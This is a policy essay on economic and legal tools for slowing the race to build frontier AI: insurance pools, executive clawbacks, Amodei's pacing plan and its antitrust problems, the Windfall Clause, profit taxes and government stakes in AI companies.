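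There is good evidence that insurance can reduce accidents when insurers know what to look for. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks in American states. After Michigan stopped paying for clean-ups from a public fund and left owners to buy private insurance priced according to risk, leaks fell by more than 20 per cent. Insurers knew from years of claims that old tanks with thin walls were more likely to leak, but they have no such record for advanced AI.

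Nuclear power offers a model for insuring against rarer and larger accidents. Each American nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damages from an accident exceed that, every reactor operator in the country must contribute to a pool of about $16 billion, so each has a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspection body, whose ratings affect what operators pay for some of their insurance.

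AI companies in such a pool would have a reason to report a reckless rival, but $16 billion might not be enough. Amodei worries that within a year or so a swarm of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A severe enough disaster would also leave nobody alive to pay or claim compensation.

SB 813 would instead give certified companies a defence in court. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes Amodei in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from liability. If a certificate protects a company in court, the company has more reason to look for a lenient certifier and less reason to fix a danger that the certifier has missed.

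### Pay that executives can lose

If a company pays an executive for a launch before its dangers appear, the executive keeps the reward even if the product later causes harm. Deferred pay and clawbacks, which let a company recover money it has already paid, are meant to influence leaders' judgement by putting that reward at risk. Dennis Muilenburg, who ran Boeing during both 737 MAX crashes, received no severance pay but left with about $62 million in pension benefits and shares.

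Since 2023, companies on the main American stock exchanges have had to recover executives' bonuses if those bonuses were based on accounts that turn out to be wrong. The rule applies to Anthropic now that it is on the Nasdaq, but it covers accounting errors, not unsafe products. Britain went further with its banks after the 2008 crisis and made the most senior bankers wait years for part of their bonuses. In 2025 its regulators roughly halved the wait, partly to help British banks compete, so rivalry between countries can weaken pay rules too.

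Companies can also evade such rules. Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen, Tai-Yuan Chen and Yangxin Yu (2015) found that managers at American companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks manipulated accounting entries less, but did more to raise reported profits in ways the clawbacks didn't cover, such as cutting research. An AI executive who could lose a bonus over a reported incident might find reasons not to classify something as an incident.

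For founders, salary and bonuses hardly matter next to their shares. A law could stop them from selling those shares for several years after a major launch. This would help only if they could see the danger, and before 2008 many bank chief executives with large shareholdings failed to see the risks their banks were taking.

### Amodei's three steps

Coordinated pacing acts on rivalry, by having competitors wait at the same time. Amodei's plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

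1. Every frontier AI company lets embedded evaluators check its training, its safeguards and whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, mainly China, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

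Evaluators come first because a company can't safely slow down if it has only a rival's promise to do the same. They also answer part of an objection in The New Indian Express. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that arms treaties have usually limited things the other side can detect, such as missiles or nuclear tests in the atmosphere, whereas it is hard to tell from outside what a data centre is doing. An evaluator inside the company could tell. But China is unlikely to let American evaluators into its laboratories, so the objection still applies to the third step.

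By November Amodei had a more definite idea of how AI development might be slowed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing in general. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the speed limit could require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing, and the government could block models it judged unsafe.

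Suppose that a company takes 120 days to build each model with the help of the last one. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days, which slows progress by about 43 per cent. If AI then became good enough to cut the building time to 30 days, the company could produce 12 generations a year without the wait but only three with it. The wait therefore matters most when AI is speeding up its own development. In practice it would slow progress less than these figures suggest, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

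### The antitrust problem and the cartel objection

Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such a deal as restricting output or slowing innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Companies have also lacked federal guidance on working with competitors since the government withdrew it in December 2024, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) notes that Amodei has therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let the companies discuss joint limits.

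The Justice Department can already tell companies by letter that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan. But the letter doesn't stop customers or competitors from suing, and a later administration could change its mind. Firm protection would require an act of Congress.

Antitrust law is strict because companies that agree to slow down together can benefit at the public's expense. In 1969 the US government sued the country's big carmakers over an agreement to share research on pollution controls. The companies had presented the agreement as cooperation in the public interest, but the government accused them of using it as cover for delaying the controls. They settled that year without admitting anything.

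A pause would let AI companies profit in some of the ways a cartel does. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut their prices. If neither faced a new model from the other, both could charge more for their current models. The leader would gain most, because a pause would protect its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and says the industry shouldn't regulate it. The American Conservative adds that costly rules would keep out start-ups and might hurt the makers of free models.

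Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, also distrusts the proposed regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on how to align AI and none on how to align the officials who would be able to stop it.

A good antitrust waiver could reduce the danger of a cartel but not remove it. The waiver could allow agreements on training and safety tests but not on prices or customers, require the companies to publish what they agree, and expire unless the government renews it. Prices might still rise, because fewer new models would come out. A law that sets the pace of AI development would avoid meetings between competitors, although the companies would lobby over its terms.

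### Progress by December 2026

Anthropic has gone furthest with the first step. It also now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help with research on future models, unless the research is about safety. Freedom Bunker reports that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google, meanwhile, has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

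METR found that Anthropic now makes about two years of progress in one. To return to its earlier pace, the company would have to stop for about 26 weeks a year. The six-week delay to its next training run is less than a quarter of that, and other research continued during the delay.

The second step still needs the government. The White House Accord supports outside evaluators and states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But it sets no limit on speed, and Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Others in Washington think pacing is too weak a measure. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

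The third step has barely begun. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China while negotiating with it. The New Indian Express cites a model of a two-country race in which the country that is behind stops racing if it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it has fewer chips. If the model is right, sharing evidence about incidents might do more for an agreement than export controls.

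### The Windfall Clause

Pacing changes how fast companies pursue the prize without changing the prize itself. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors proposed in 2020, would share the profits more widely. An AI company would promise, while huge profits are still only a possibility, to give away a large part of them if they arrive. The amount would depend on the company's profit as a share of world economic output.

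Suppose that a company gives nothing from profits below 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, 20 per cent of the next band up to 10 per cent of output, and half of anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the first two thresholds are $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. If a company earned Amodei's $3 trillion in revenue and kept half of it as profit, it would owe:

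($1,080 billion × 0.01) + ($300 billion × 0.20) = $70.8 billion

That is about 5 per cent of its $1.5 trillion profit. If it kept only a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would owe $6.3 billion, less than 1 per cent of that profit. A promise like this would cost OpenAI or Anthropic nothing today, because neither is close to the first threshold, so they should be willing to make it early. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $132 billion in 2025 but would have owed only about $120 million. All these companies would have a strong reason to break the promise or move profits elsewhere once they owed large sums. OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns before the cap had reduced any payments to them.

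A windfall clause would do more to spread wealth than to slow a race. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams that know nothing about each other's capability face a 44 per cent risk of disaster if the prize is nine times as large as their loss from a disaster. If the winner must give a fifth of the prize to strangers, the risk falls only to 43 per cent, because losing is still as bad. If the same fifth goes to the losing team, the risk falls to 24 per cent. A clause aimed at safety would therefore have to give rivals a share, for example by having AI companies own stakes in one another. This is fairer to shareholders than to the rest of the world, and antitrust law discourages this kind of arrangement.

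### Taxes on AI profits

A tax has the advantage that companies can't back out of it when profits arrive. In an essay published in June, Amodei named tax among the policies that need rethinking. But an ordinary profit tax does little by itself to encourage caution. If the government takes half of the profit in the worked example, hurrying is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 3.8, so the firm still hurries.

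The tax does make other measures work better. Waiting now costs the firm 0.7 instead of 1.4, so a penalty of 14 per accident is enough to make it wait, instead of 28. This assumes that the firm can't deduct the penalty from its taxes and can afford to pay it. Paying is still a problem because the business is worth only 5 after tax.

Norway shows that a very high tax need not drive an industry away. It takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits and has saved the money in a fund worth about $2 trillion. Companies keep drilling because the oil is in Norway and because the state also bears much of the cost of exploration. An AI company could more easily move some of its business abroad, so a tax this high on AI profits would probably need international agreement.

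### Governments with a share of the profits

A government could also own part of the AI companies. Officials in the Trump administration have discussed this, and the US government took a stake of about a tenth in the chip maker Intel in 2025. Public stakes would spread the gains to people who own no shares. Stakes with enough votes would also give the government a say in when a company releases a model.

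But a government that shares the gains from AI also has a reason to hurry its development, which strengthens the influence of money on politics. Something like this happened after the American states settled with the tobacco companies in 1998. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a ruling that it had misled smokers of "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states. More than thirty state attorneys general then asked the court to reduce the bond, because states that had sued the industry for making people ill now depended on its payments.

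Norway has a similar conflict. It has strict climate policies at home but keeps exploring for oil, whose profits pay for its pensions and public services.

The objection applies to taxes as well as shares, and governments already tax profits. The United States takes 21 per cent of a company's profit in federal tax. If it also owned a tenth of the company, it would be entitled to a tenth of the remaining 79 per cent, for a total of about 29 per cent. The stake would therefore add to a financial interest the government already has. It may still affect politics out of proportion to its size, because voters and ministers can watch the share price every day.

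The stake could be designed to reduce the problem. People whom ministers can't dismiss could run the fund, and the agency that regulates AI could be kept out of managing it. A fund that owned a little of every company would also have less reason to hurry than one that held only AI shares, because it would lose money on hospitals, banks and airlines if an AI accident shut them down.
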